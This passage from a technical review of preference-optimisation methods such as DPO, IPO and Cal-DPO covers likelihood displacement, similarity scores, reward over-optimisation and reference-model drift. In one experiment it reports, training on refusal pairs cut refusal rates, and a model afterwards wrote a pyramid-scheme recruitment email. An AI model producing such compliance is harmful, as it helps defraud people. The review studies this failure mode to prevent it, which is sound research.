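These figures overstate the lasting damage, because they give the largest fall between any two steps of a run. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps and then fell back, but at step 100 it was still 0.18 above its starting value. The surge in "Yes" after training on "No" over "Never" was also temporary. "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 100 the largest gains were for "no" and "No" with a space in front, which had gained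 0.84 together. The experiment shows that displacement can reverse a model's answer even in a very simple setting, though here the reversal lasted for only part of the training.

### How a third word gains

The explanation depends on the last step of a language model's computation. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Every token z in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, its unembedding W_z. The token's logit is the inner product of h and W_z, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

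If training changes only the unembeddings and h stays fixed, the chosen token can never become less likely, for the same reason as in the simple model with a separate logit for each response. Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect in this setting, so Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing alone cannot explain displacement. In a real model, h changes too. A gradient step moves it in the direction W_w − W_l, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. The logit of any token z then changes by

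ε · ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩

where ε is a small step size and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. A token that appears nowhere in the pair can therefore gain more than the chosen one.

Suppose that unembeddings have only two entries, and the first measures how strongly a word expresses agreement. The unembedding of "No" is (−3, 6), that of "Never" is (−6, 6), and that of "Yes" is (6, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (3, 0), which points towards agreement because "No" is the milder refusal.

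| Token | Starting probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.6 | −9ε | −7.2ε |
| Never (rejected) | 0.1 | −18ε | −16.2ε |
| Yes | 0.3 | +18ε | +19.8ε |

The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 9ε, so the preference loss falls, but "Yes" gains the most. The same step also adjusts the unembeddings. This adjustment always favours the chosen token, but in this example it recovers only about 0.7ε.

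The general theorem of Razin and colleagues shows that the chosen token loses more probability when its unembedding points in a similar direction to the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction of the difference between the two. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" had a length of 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. Training on this pair therefore moved the hidden embedding almost at right angles to the unembedding of "No".

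### A similarity score for whole responses

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every position, and the theorem for this case adds up inner products between them. Those between the chosen and the rejected response mostly lower the chosen response's probability, while those within the chosen response mostly raise it. Each has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

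CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen response, H_l is the same sum for the rejected response, and ‖H_w‖² is the inner product of H_w with itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Scoring a dataset takes one pass and no training.

For example, if a chosen response of two tokens has H_w = (3, 1), then ‖H_w‖² is 10. Pairing it with a rejected response of four tokens with H_l = (5, 2) gives a score of 17 − 10 = 7. Pairing it with a rejected response of two tokens with H_l = (1, 3) gives a score of 6 − 10 = −4. The first pair should therefore cause more displacement.

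Part of the difference between these scores comes from length. A length-normalised version divides each sum by the number of tokens and gives −0.375 for the first pair and −1 for the second. CHES also depends on more than similarity. A pair of identical responses scores zero, but a pair whose rejected response resembles the chosen one and is longer can score well above zero.

The theory behind the CHES score makes strong simplifications. It assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding independently, whereas a real network computes them all with the same parameters. It also describes the change at a single moment of training, not over the whole run. Setting the coefficients to one is a rough approximation, since only about 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked. The case for CHES therefore depends on how well it predicts what happens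 in practice.

To test it, they scored pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm with three models. For each model they formed five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They then trained the model on each subset separately with one pass of DPO. On UltraFeedback, each step up in score brought more displacement in all three models. Chosen responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring subset and much less likely in the highest-scoring one. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

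Two simpler measures of similarity failed to predict displacement. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which earlier work had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. When pairs were grouped by either measure, chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset, including those with the most similar pairs.

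It is unclear how much of CHES's success comes from response length. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one, and one of the lowest-scoring pairs consisted of a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token non-answer. Razin and colleagues used the score without length correction in the percentile test, and they did not compare it with a measure of length difference.

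### Training to refuse that led to fewer refusals

In ordinary conversation many answers are good, so displacement is often harmless. It can be harmful when a model should refuse a dangerous request, because the probability lost by one refusal can move to a response that complies. Razin and colleagues tested this on 435 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, using about 370 for training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every request. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above other responses, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label.

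Training on these pairs made the models refuse fewer requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out requests. For example, Llama 3 wrote a recruitment email for a pyramid scheme after training, although both of its responses in the training pair had been refusals.

The models already refused most requests before training, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal to raise that of another, much as it had done with "Never" and "No". Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers both had higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer. Training on either kind of matched pair alone also lowered the refusal rate.

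Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and refusal rates rose above their starting level instead of dropping. Adding a supervised term on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but left refusal rates lower than filtering did. DPO on "gold" pairs, which set a human-labelled refusal against a human-labelled compliant answer from various other models, did not reduce refusals either.

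The table shows how the log-probability of chosen responses changed in each case.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

These results complicate the explanation, because filtering increased refusals the most but still left the chosen responses far less likely than before. The supervised term made the chosen responses more likely but increased refusals less. The model could therefore learn to refuse more often without preventing displacement. Filtering more likely worked because most of the remaining pairs set a refusal against compliance, so training made compliance less likely and the lost probability went to other refusals.

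The filter also discards most of the data. It keeps 5% of the training set, about 18 pairs, which is less than one full batch of 32. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Some of the benefit may come from training less, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no random subset of the same size. A developer with a large general dataset could hardly discard 85% of it, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES improves general instruction following. They also used a high learning rate, 50 times the rate in the percentile test, because they chose the largest one at which the loss still fell.

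#### The same effects under IPO

Razin and colleagues repeated all three experiments with IPO. In the one-word runs, the chosen word's probability fell by between 0.01 and 0.87. The largest fall came when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", and "Yes" again gained probability. In the refusal experiment, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 73.4 in Gemma and 65.9 in Llama 3, more than with DPO. A loss with a finite target can therefore still cause severe displacement, as one would expect from the shared gradient.

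However, they set IPO's coefficient to 0.01, which puts the target margin at 50. In the one-word runs, higher coefficients hardly changed the log-probabilities. The results show that a distant target does not prevent displacement, but they provide little evidence about a close one. In Mouiche and Bahi's runs on Pythia-410M, IPO had a smaller margin than DPO and much less displacement.

### Whose responses to train on

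Pairs can also be chosen by who wrote them. Off-policy pairs come from other models or people, and on-policy pairs come from the model in training. The SLiC-HF study compared off-policy pairs with samples from the supervised model that training starts from, which are on-policy at the beginning of training. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human-labelled pairs, the model's summaries grew steadily longer, and they suspect that unfamiliar summaries from other models were the cause. They also had the starting model write eight summaries of each post. A ranking model compared these in a knockout tournament, and each of the seven comparisons gave a training pair. Training on these pairs converged reliably.

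The three systems differed less in final quality than in their training curves. The table shows how often the ranking model ranked each system's summaries above human-written ones. All three systems used the human-written summaries for the supervised term.

| Training pairs | Win rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' summaries, human labels | 82.92% | 41.0 |
| Own samples, labelled by a reward model | 82.42% | 38.4 |
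| Own samples, labelled by the ranking model | 86.21% | 38.0 |

The first figure depends on stopping training at the right moment, because Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint. With the checkpoint chosen this way, direct training did as well as training on the model's own samples with reward-model labels. The higher score in the last row may be partly inflated, since the same ranking model labelled the pairs and scored the results. On-policy pairs clearly made training more stable here, but there is only weak evidence that they improved the summaries.

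Human raters preferred the version with reward-model labels over PPO 56% of the time, which was not a statistically significant lead. They preferred the version with ranking-model labels over PPO 66% of the time.

Theory gives stronger support to on-policy pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, with large enough batches, each round of on-policy DPO produces a policy that covers good responses better, which makes the next round more accurate. A method that samples only from the starting model lacks this feedback, and the paper proves that it can need exponentially more data.

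Experimental results are more mixed. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained three models for two rounds, with every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. Llama 3 gained more from its own responses, while Phi-2 gained more from other models' responses. Zephyr gained more from its own responses only after a first round on off-policy pairs. The paper's explanation is that a model must first learn preferred behaviour from outside responses, and can then refine it by comparing its own.

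Repeated on-policy training has a further risk, which *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses for IPO. IPO's optimal policy depends on win rates against the responses in the data, so it changes with the sampling distribution. For example, if A beats B 75% of the time, each beats C 95% of the time, and all three are sampled equally, A's win rate is 0.17 above B's. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the reference's ratio of A to B by 5.3. If a better model samples A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%, the difference grows to 0.225 and the multiplier to 9.5. The difference grows because comparisons with C don't separate A from B, and a better model produces fewer of them.

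When the trained model generates the responses for the next round of training, this effect can compound from round to round. Chen and colleagues prove that aggressive updates on mostly on-policy data can collapse the policy onto a few responses, or make it oscillate if preferences form a cycle. They find similar behaviour for DPO.

The refusal experiment shows another weakness of on-policy pairs. All of its training pairs came from the model itself, and they were harmful because a model that usually refuses tends to produce two refusals. Gold pairs from other models avoided the problem. On-policy sampling may limit squeezing, as Ren argues, but it can also produce pairs that are too similar, and this similarity increases as the model becomes more consistent.

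### Pairs with a large quality gap

A more direct way to avoid similar pairs is to build them from models of very different ability. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) even argue that neither response needs to be better than what the model being trained can already write, because the model can learn how to improve from the difference between the two.

The first test of this hypothesis counted the bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Supervised training on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO with the same three-heading answers as chosen responses and two-heading answers as rejected ones raised it to 81.1, with almost every word in a heading. Reversing the labels reduced it to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings on both sides left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The results support the hypothesis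 and show that DPO can push a feature far beyond its level in the training data.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. Its original preference data uses responses from strong models of up to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. They instead paired a chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a rejected response from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and used no judge. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 before DPO to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data.

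To find out how large the gap should be, they built 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen models, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated the responses on a five-point scale. Benchmark scores rose as the average rating gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made the trained model worse. One paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with those from the 32-billion-parameter model, and the other paired them with those from the 14-billion-parameter model. Training on either dataset made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely.

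These two failures fit the claim that similar pairs cause harmful displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest instead that both responses were much better than the model's own, so DPO pushed down good behaviour. They didn't measure CHES scores, and a gap in quality is not the same as a difference in hidden embeddings.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected responses helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen responses. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance changed little. Better chosen responses improved performance even when the gap stayed the same.

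Their theory makes the disagreement easier to judge. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions p_w and p_l, the policy that minimises DPO's loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (p_w(y|x)/p_l(y|x))^(1/β)

If the two distributions are the same, the policy stays at the reference, which agrees with the result for three headings on both sides. Pan and colleagues also point out that if the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, the optimum is p_w, so the model learns to match the chosen responses. At the usual β of 0.1, it moves much further from the reference than the chosen responses are. For example, if good answers make up 20% of the reference model's responses and 30% of the chosen ones, the optimal policy gives good answers 30% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. The trained model can therefore be better than the chosen responses.

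The experiments also conflict less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues found that gains were smaller when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the one being trained, and that improving the chosen responses beyond the trained model's own level added little. This suggests that the quality of the chosen responses matters up to a threshold, while a wide enough gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses matters both below and above it.

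Current training recipes include delta learning. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 150,000 pairs that contrasted reasoning by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning by a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Despite this wide gap, plain DPO lowered the model's accuracy. The same recipe caused no such drop in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so the pairs alone did not cause it. Instella-MoE sends each token to a few of its 64 specialised subnetworks, called experts, and a load-balancing mechanism from earlier training kept changing which ones. With this mechanism on, DPO changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens. When Liu and colleagues switched it off, the figure fell to 5%, and DPO improved the quality of responses without harming the model's reasoning.

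## The view that drift from the starting model is the real problem

A fall in the probability of chosen responses may be a normal part of successful training. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should expect it whenever they follow the usual DPO recipe. The later scaling-law study by Rafailov and colleagues found that models improve during this fall and get worse only once they have moved too far from the reference model. If that is right, raising the probability of chosen responses doesn't address the underlying problem, and developers should instead control how far the model moves from the reference model.

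### Why the average log-ratio falls

Suppose we draw responses from the reference model and average their log-ratios. Written as a sum, the average is

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = −Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · log[π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first step inverts the fraction, which flips the sign of the logarithm. The second uses the definition of KL divergence, with the reference first. Since KL divergence is never negative, the average log-ratio is zero at the start of training and below zero for every policy that differs from the reference, however good.

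The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows this. At β = 1, the optimal policy changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which raises the average reward from 0.7 to 1.35. The log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and +0.97, and they average −0.33 when weighted by the reference's probabilities.

Chosen responses are a different sample, so the identity does not apply to them automatically. Let p_w be the distribution that the chosen responses come from. Adding and subtracting log p_w gives their average log-ratio:

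KL(p_w ‖ π_ref) − KL(p_w ‖ π)

The first term measures how badly the reference fits the chosen responses. The second term is never negative, so the average log-ratio of chosen responses can rise by at most the first term. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses before DPO, as the original DPO paper recommends. If the reference fit them perfectly, the first term would be zero and the average could only fall.

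The training curves in *From r to Q* match this. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, the log-ratios of both chosen and rejected responses fell when supervised training came first. Without it, the average log-ratio showed no clear trend, and the log-ratio of chosen responses stayed above zero. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they used a separate algorithm, Contrastive Preference Learning, on a robot bin-picking task.

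However, the identity constrains only an average, so it does not require any particular response to become less likely. In Razin and colleagues' one-word experiment, OLMo-1B gave "No" a probability of 0.85 before training, and DPO lowered it to 0.01. Raising it to 0.99 would also have satisfied the identity, because the losses on all other words would have outweighed the gain on "No" (0.13 − 0.41 = −0.28). The identity also does not limit how far the average should fall. *From r to Q* itself warns that DPO may lower the probability of all the training data in favour of responses absent from the data.

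### Win rate against distance

The scaling-law study measured how summary quality changes as a model moves further from its starting point. It trained three sizes of Pythia model with DPO, IPO and the hinge form of SLiC, using seven values of β. Each run started from a model fine-tuned on TL;DR and made one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. At several points in each run, the model summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared these summaries with the dataset's own.

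With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. In runs with a small β, which constrains the model only loosely, the win rate peaked about a quarter of the way through the data, though the divergence kept increasing. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring runs could be noise. But the same rise and fall appeared with every loss, and DPO and SLiC also produced it with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the Helpful and Harmless data.

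IPO drifted least at a given β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC behaved like each other. Some of IPO's advantage may come from the scale of β. The study used the (z − 1)² version of IPO, and near the start of training DPO needs twice the β to regularise as strongly as that version. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher divergence than the larger models and began to degrade almost immediately.

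Rafailov and colleagues fitted the hump with a formula that earlier researchers had used for RLHF with a separate reward model:

win rate ≈ d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fit about as well, so the data are stronger evidence for a peak than for this particular formula.

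They found the same hump when they plotted win rates against the average log-ratio of held-out chosen responses, which approximates −KL(π_ref ‖ π). The summaries therefore improved while the chosen responses became less likely.

A developer could not have found the peak from the usual training statistics. With DPO and SLiC, a run's win rate was almost unrelated to its implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher log-ratio. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss did not predict win rate any better.

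Longer answers explain only part of the decline. Adding a penalty on length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Length predicted the implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features of the data, of which length is the most obvious.

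Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in a more controlled setting. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model both to relabel a summarisation dataset and to judge the results, so the labels and the judge agreed by construction. Across six losses, including those of DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates peaked at about the same height and the same KL divergence, but at different values of β. This is good evidence that distance from the starting model predicts quality better than the choice of loss does.

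### Why a fixed dataset limits drift poorly

β is supposed to limit the distance, but the penalty on squared margins that it controls covers only responses in the dataset. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, half the average squared margin equals the variance of the log-ratio over that distribution.

The variance of the log-ratios does not change when they all shift by the same amount. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and the dataset contains only A and B. A policy that cuts A and B to a tenth of their reference probabilities gives C about 0.9. The log-ratios of A and B are both −2.3, so their variance is zero, and the penalty is too. But the KL divergence from the reference is 5.9, almost all of it due to C.

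Even without unseen responses, the penalty can have local minima where the policy differs from the reference. In Tang and colleagues' one-parameter example, the reference is a curve with three bumps, centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The policy is the same curve shifted sideways by an adjustable amount c, and the data come from three narrower bumps at random positions. Both the KL divergence and the squared penalty are zero at c = 0, but the penalty has other local minima because it compares the two curves only where the data lie. Tang and colleagues found such a case within five random draws.

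In practice, training starts with the policy equal to the reference, where KL divergence and the squared penalty agree. Tang and colleagues tracked both in a 700-million-parameter summarisation model. With a large β they rose together, but with a small β they stopped doing so as the penalty grew. Tang and colleagues also warn that KL divergence varies about ten times as much as the penalty even where the two agree. This is true only of absolute changes, since in the range they describe both rose a hundredfold, the divergence from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2.

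*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions of the two gradients on a problem with four responses. At a large β, they pointed almost the same way. They diverged as β fell, and at the smallest values they could point in partly opposite directions. The penalty is therefore least reliable when β is small, where training is loosely constrained and the penalty is most needed.

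To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each of three steps. The network first learned three example paths by imitation, then trained on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that were in neither dataset, mostly to a few of them. The pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs differed a lot, and some kept much of the probability on the preferred path, as one would expect from a loss with many equally good solutions.

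### Stopping early and choosing β

The simplest remedy is to save checkpoints during training, have a judge compare their answers, and keep the checkpoint with the best answers. DPO was meant to avoid sampling and judging, but this remedy needs far less of both than PPO does.

More recent models still benefit from early stopping. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR for two passes, using the same reward model to label the pairs and evaluate the summaries. At β = 0.01, most methods reached their best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. These included DPO with a length penalty and DPO with an added supervised term on chosen responses. The exception was χPO, which adds a stronger penalty on large probability ratios. The supervised term directly counteracts likelihood displacement, so its failure to prevent the decline suggests that over-optimisation needs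 a separate remedy.

Their own method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight, a factor that corrects for the difference between the distribution that supplied the data and the one of interest:

w = [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

If the pairs come from the reference model, this makes the average loss match what it would be on the policy's own responses. For long responses the weights vary wildly, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them. (Their printed formula takes the maximum of the weight and the cap, where a cap requires the minimum.)

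The importance weight also practically stops training on a pair once likelihood displacement has made its responses much less likely than they were under the starting model. Suppose the chosen response's log-ratio has fallen to −3 and the rejected one's to −5. At β = 0.01, the scaled margin is only 0.02, so plain DPO still gives the pair's gradient 99% of its initial weight. IS-DPO multiplies that by an importance weight of e^(−8), or about 0.0003, which leaves almost nothing. At β = 0.01, the IS-DPO runs levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30, without using a validation set to decide when to stop.

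On ordinary benchmarks the gains were smaller. After one pass through the Helpful and Harmless data with β = 0.05, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 6.3% for IS-DPO, 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for χPO. The theory also assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the training pairs, which is rarely true of public datasets. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) seeks a guarantee that doesn't require knowing where the responses came from.

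A larger β also limits drift, but this helps only up to a point. In Tang and colleagues' controlled experiment, DPO did best overall at a β of about 1. At 0.01 it easily drifted far enough to lose quality, and at 100 it stayed too close to the starting model to improve much. When they trained on the original human labels and used a PaLM 2 model as the judge, the best values for nearly all losses lay between 0.1 and 1. These values are higher than the 0.01 to 0.1 common in later work on larger models, so they probably don't transfer to those models.

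Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust β for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how clearly the policy would separate the chosen response from the rejected one if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. It moves the policy's logits a little further from the reference's to simulate a smaller β, or a little closer to simulate a larger one, which needs no extra pass through either model. If either change would make the separation clearer, the method moves β in that direction for that pair at that step. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO.

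### Whether distance itself does the harm

The hump shows only a correlation between distance from the starting model and the decline. In the scaling-law study, distance grew because training went on longer or β was smaller. Both changes also widen the margins, lengthen the answers and leave more time for squeezing, any of which could cause the decline even if the rise in KL divergence does not.

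The finding that quality improves while chosen responses become less likely may also not hold for tasks other than summarisation. A post has many acceptable summaries, so the probability that a chosen summary loses can go to another good one. If a question has only one right answer, the probability that answer loses can only go to wrong ones. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment showed that lost probability can even go to harmful answers.

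A measure of distance also doesn't show which responses gained or lost probability. Suppose the reference model gives a chosen response a probability of 0.4, an equally good alternative 0.3 and a bad response 0.3. One policy changes these to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Both have a KL divergence of 0.28 from the reference, but the second gives the bad response twice as often.

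A better test is to let the model move further from its starting point and see whether quality suffers. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) does this by updating the reference model during training. A hard update replaces the reference with the current policy after a set number of steps, while a soft update blends the policy's parameters into the reference at every step. With either update, the loss no longer ties the policy to the original model.

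They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Helpful and Harmless data at a range of β values, and GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low divergence from the starting model, models trained with fixed and updated references did about equally well. At higher divergence, the models with a fixed reference got worse, while those with an updated one kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak. Lowering β with a fixed reference did not produce the same result.

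The table shows length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, with either a hard update every 32 steps or a soft update that moves the reference 80% of the way to the policy.

| Method | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed reference | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| DPO, soft update | 27.3 | 43.5 |
| DPO, hard update | 27.7 | 42.8 |
| IPO, fixed reference | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| IPO, soft update | 29.5 | 43.6 |
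| IPO, hard update | 28.1 | 42.6 |

The fixed-reference figures come from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues copied, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of runs. Their direct comparisons on Pythia were less one-sided. On the dialogues, DPO with soft updates beat plain DPO by 42% to 32% at 2.8 billion parameters but lost by 35% to 41% at 6.9 billion.

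Still, these results count against the simplest version of the drift view. If distance from the starting model alone caused the harm, a method that allows more of it should do worse. The results fit better with the idea that the harm comes from probability moving to responses outside the data. In a small tree problem like the one above, DPO and IPO raised the probability of unseen paths, while the versions with updated references lowered it and made the chosen path more likely.

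The reason updating the reference model helps is less clear. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that DPO's loss becomes so flat at large margins that training can't reverse a fall in the chosen responses' probability. The curvature σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.02 at z = 4, and resetting the reference brings z back to zero. But IPO's loss has the same curvature at every margin, and IPO gained more from updating than DPO did.

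Frequent reference updates also change the loss. With an 80% soft update at every step, the reference stays close to the policy, so every margin stays near zero and every pair gets nearly the same weight. DPO and IPO then both approach the linear loss f(z) = −z, which would explain why their soft-update scores on the instruct model are almost identical. In the original DPO experiments, this kind of constant weighting led the model to produce strings of "when". It may work here because training is short enough to end before the text breaks down.

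Later work has also found drawbacks to updating the reference model. Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the Helpful and Harmless data at four values of β. Both kinds of reference update moved the model further from its starting point than DPO did, and neither performed as well as ε-DPO at the same divergence. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO also had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, though updating the reference gave a higher uncorrected win rate (47% against 45%).

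An updated reference can also degrade. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that when an image generator's reference is updated freely, it can lose its ability to produce good images, and the model in training then degenerates too. The paper's remedy is to freeze the reference once it has moved a set distance from the original model, which restores a looser limit on drift. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar risk in iterative DPO, where each round's final policy becomes the next round's reference. If noisy labels distort the policy in one round, the next round measures every log-ratio against the distorted model, and the error can grow.

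## The view that each response needs an absolute target: calibration

Stopping early or updating the reference model limits how far training goes, but neither sets the probability that a response should reach. DPO, IPO and the hinge form of SLiC don't set it either, because they depend only on the difference between two log-ratios. Xiao and colleagues consider this the main fault of contrastive training. Their method, Cal-DPO, gives each response's log-ratio its own target. They call this calibration, a word with two other meanings in the same literature.

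### Three meanings of calibration

In SLiC, a model is calibrated if its probabilities rank responses by quality. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for models that write summaries, questions and short answers. Such models often use beam search, an algorithm that extends several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable one. A wider search finds more probable texts, but beyond a certain width their quality falls, because the model gives some poor texts a high probability. Zhao and colleagues blame the training data, which usually has only one target text per input, so the model never learns how two imperfect outputs compare. Developers had worked around the problem by correcting for length and banning repeated phrases.

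The original SLiC adds a stage after supervised training, in which the model generates several candidates for each training input. The method scores each candidate by how closely the model's internal representations of it match those of the target text. A hinge loss then trains the model to give the closer candidate in each pair a higher log-probability than the other. On four summarisation datasets, removing the length correction lowered the supervised model's overall score by about 5% but the calibrated model's by only 0.1%. The calibrated model's summaries also kept improving as the search considered more candidates, up to the 20 that Zhao and colleagues tried.

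They also tested a loss in which the required gap grew with the difference in the candidates' similarity to the target. It improved the score by 3.6%, compared with 4.3% for the plain hinge. They conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the exact size of the differences between them, which is nearly the opposite of the argument for Cal-DPO.

DPO does not reliably produce this kind of calibration. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that a DPO model often violates the ranking its own rewards imply, which agrees with the low ranking accuracies Chen and colleagues measured.

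In Cal-DPO, calibration means that each response's log-ratio equals its reward divided by β. Cal-DPO doesn't train for calibration in the ordinary sense, in which a model that says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers gets about 80 of them right.

### How Cal-DPO sets its targets

Xiao and colleagues call a policy calibrated if every response in the dataset satisfies

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y)/β

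Most preference datasets contain no rewards, so they assign a reward of +1/2 to every chosen response and −1/2 to every rejected one. Let a be the log-ratio of the chosen response and b that of the rejected one. The Cal-DPO loss is

L = −log σ(a − b) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))²

The first term is DPO's loss with β set to 1. The squared terms pull the chosen response's log-ratio towards +1/(2β) and the rejected response's towards −1/(2β). At β = 0.1, these targets are +5 and −5.

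The table compares two policies on the same pair.

| | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | Squared terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | +3 | −3 | 0.44 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Second policy | −7 | −13 | 0.44 | 144 + 64 = 208 |

The first policy makes the chosen response about 20 times as likely as the reference does, and the second makes it about 1,100 times less likely. Their margins are equal, so DPO gives both policies the same loss. The squared terms are much smaller for the first policy. Under the second, they push up the probability of the rejected response as well as the chosen one, because the rejected response's log-ratio of −13 is already below its target. Cal-DPO therefore limits the downward push that causes squeezing.

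A little algebra shows how Cal-DPO relates to IPO. With ρ = a − b, the squared terms equal

½(ρ − 1/β)² + ½(a + b)²

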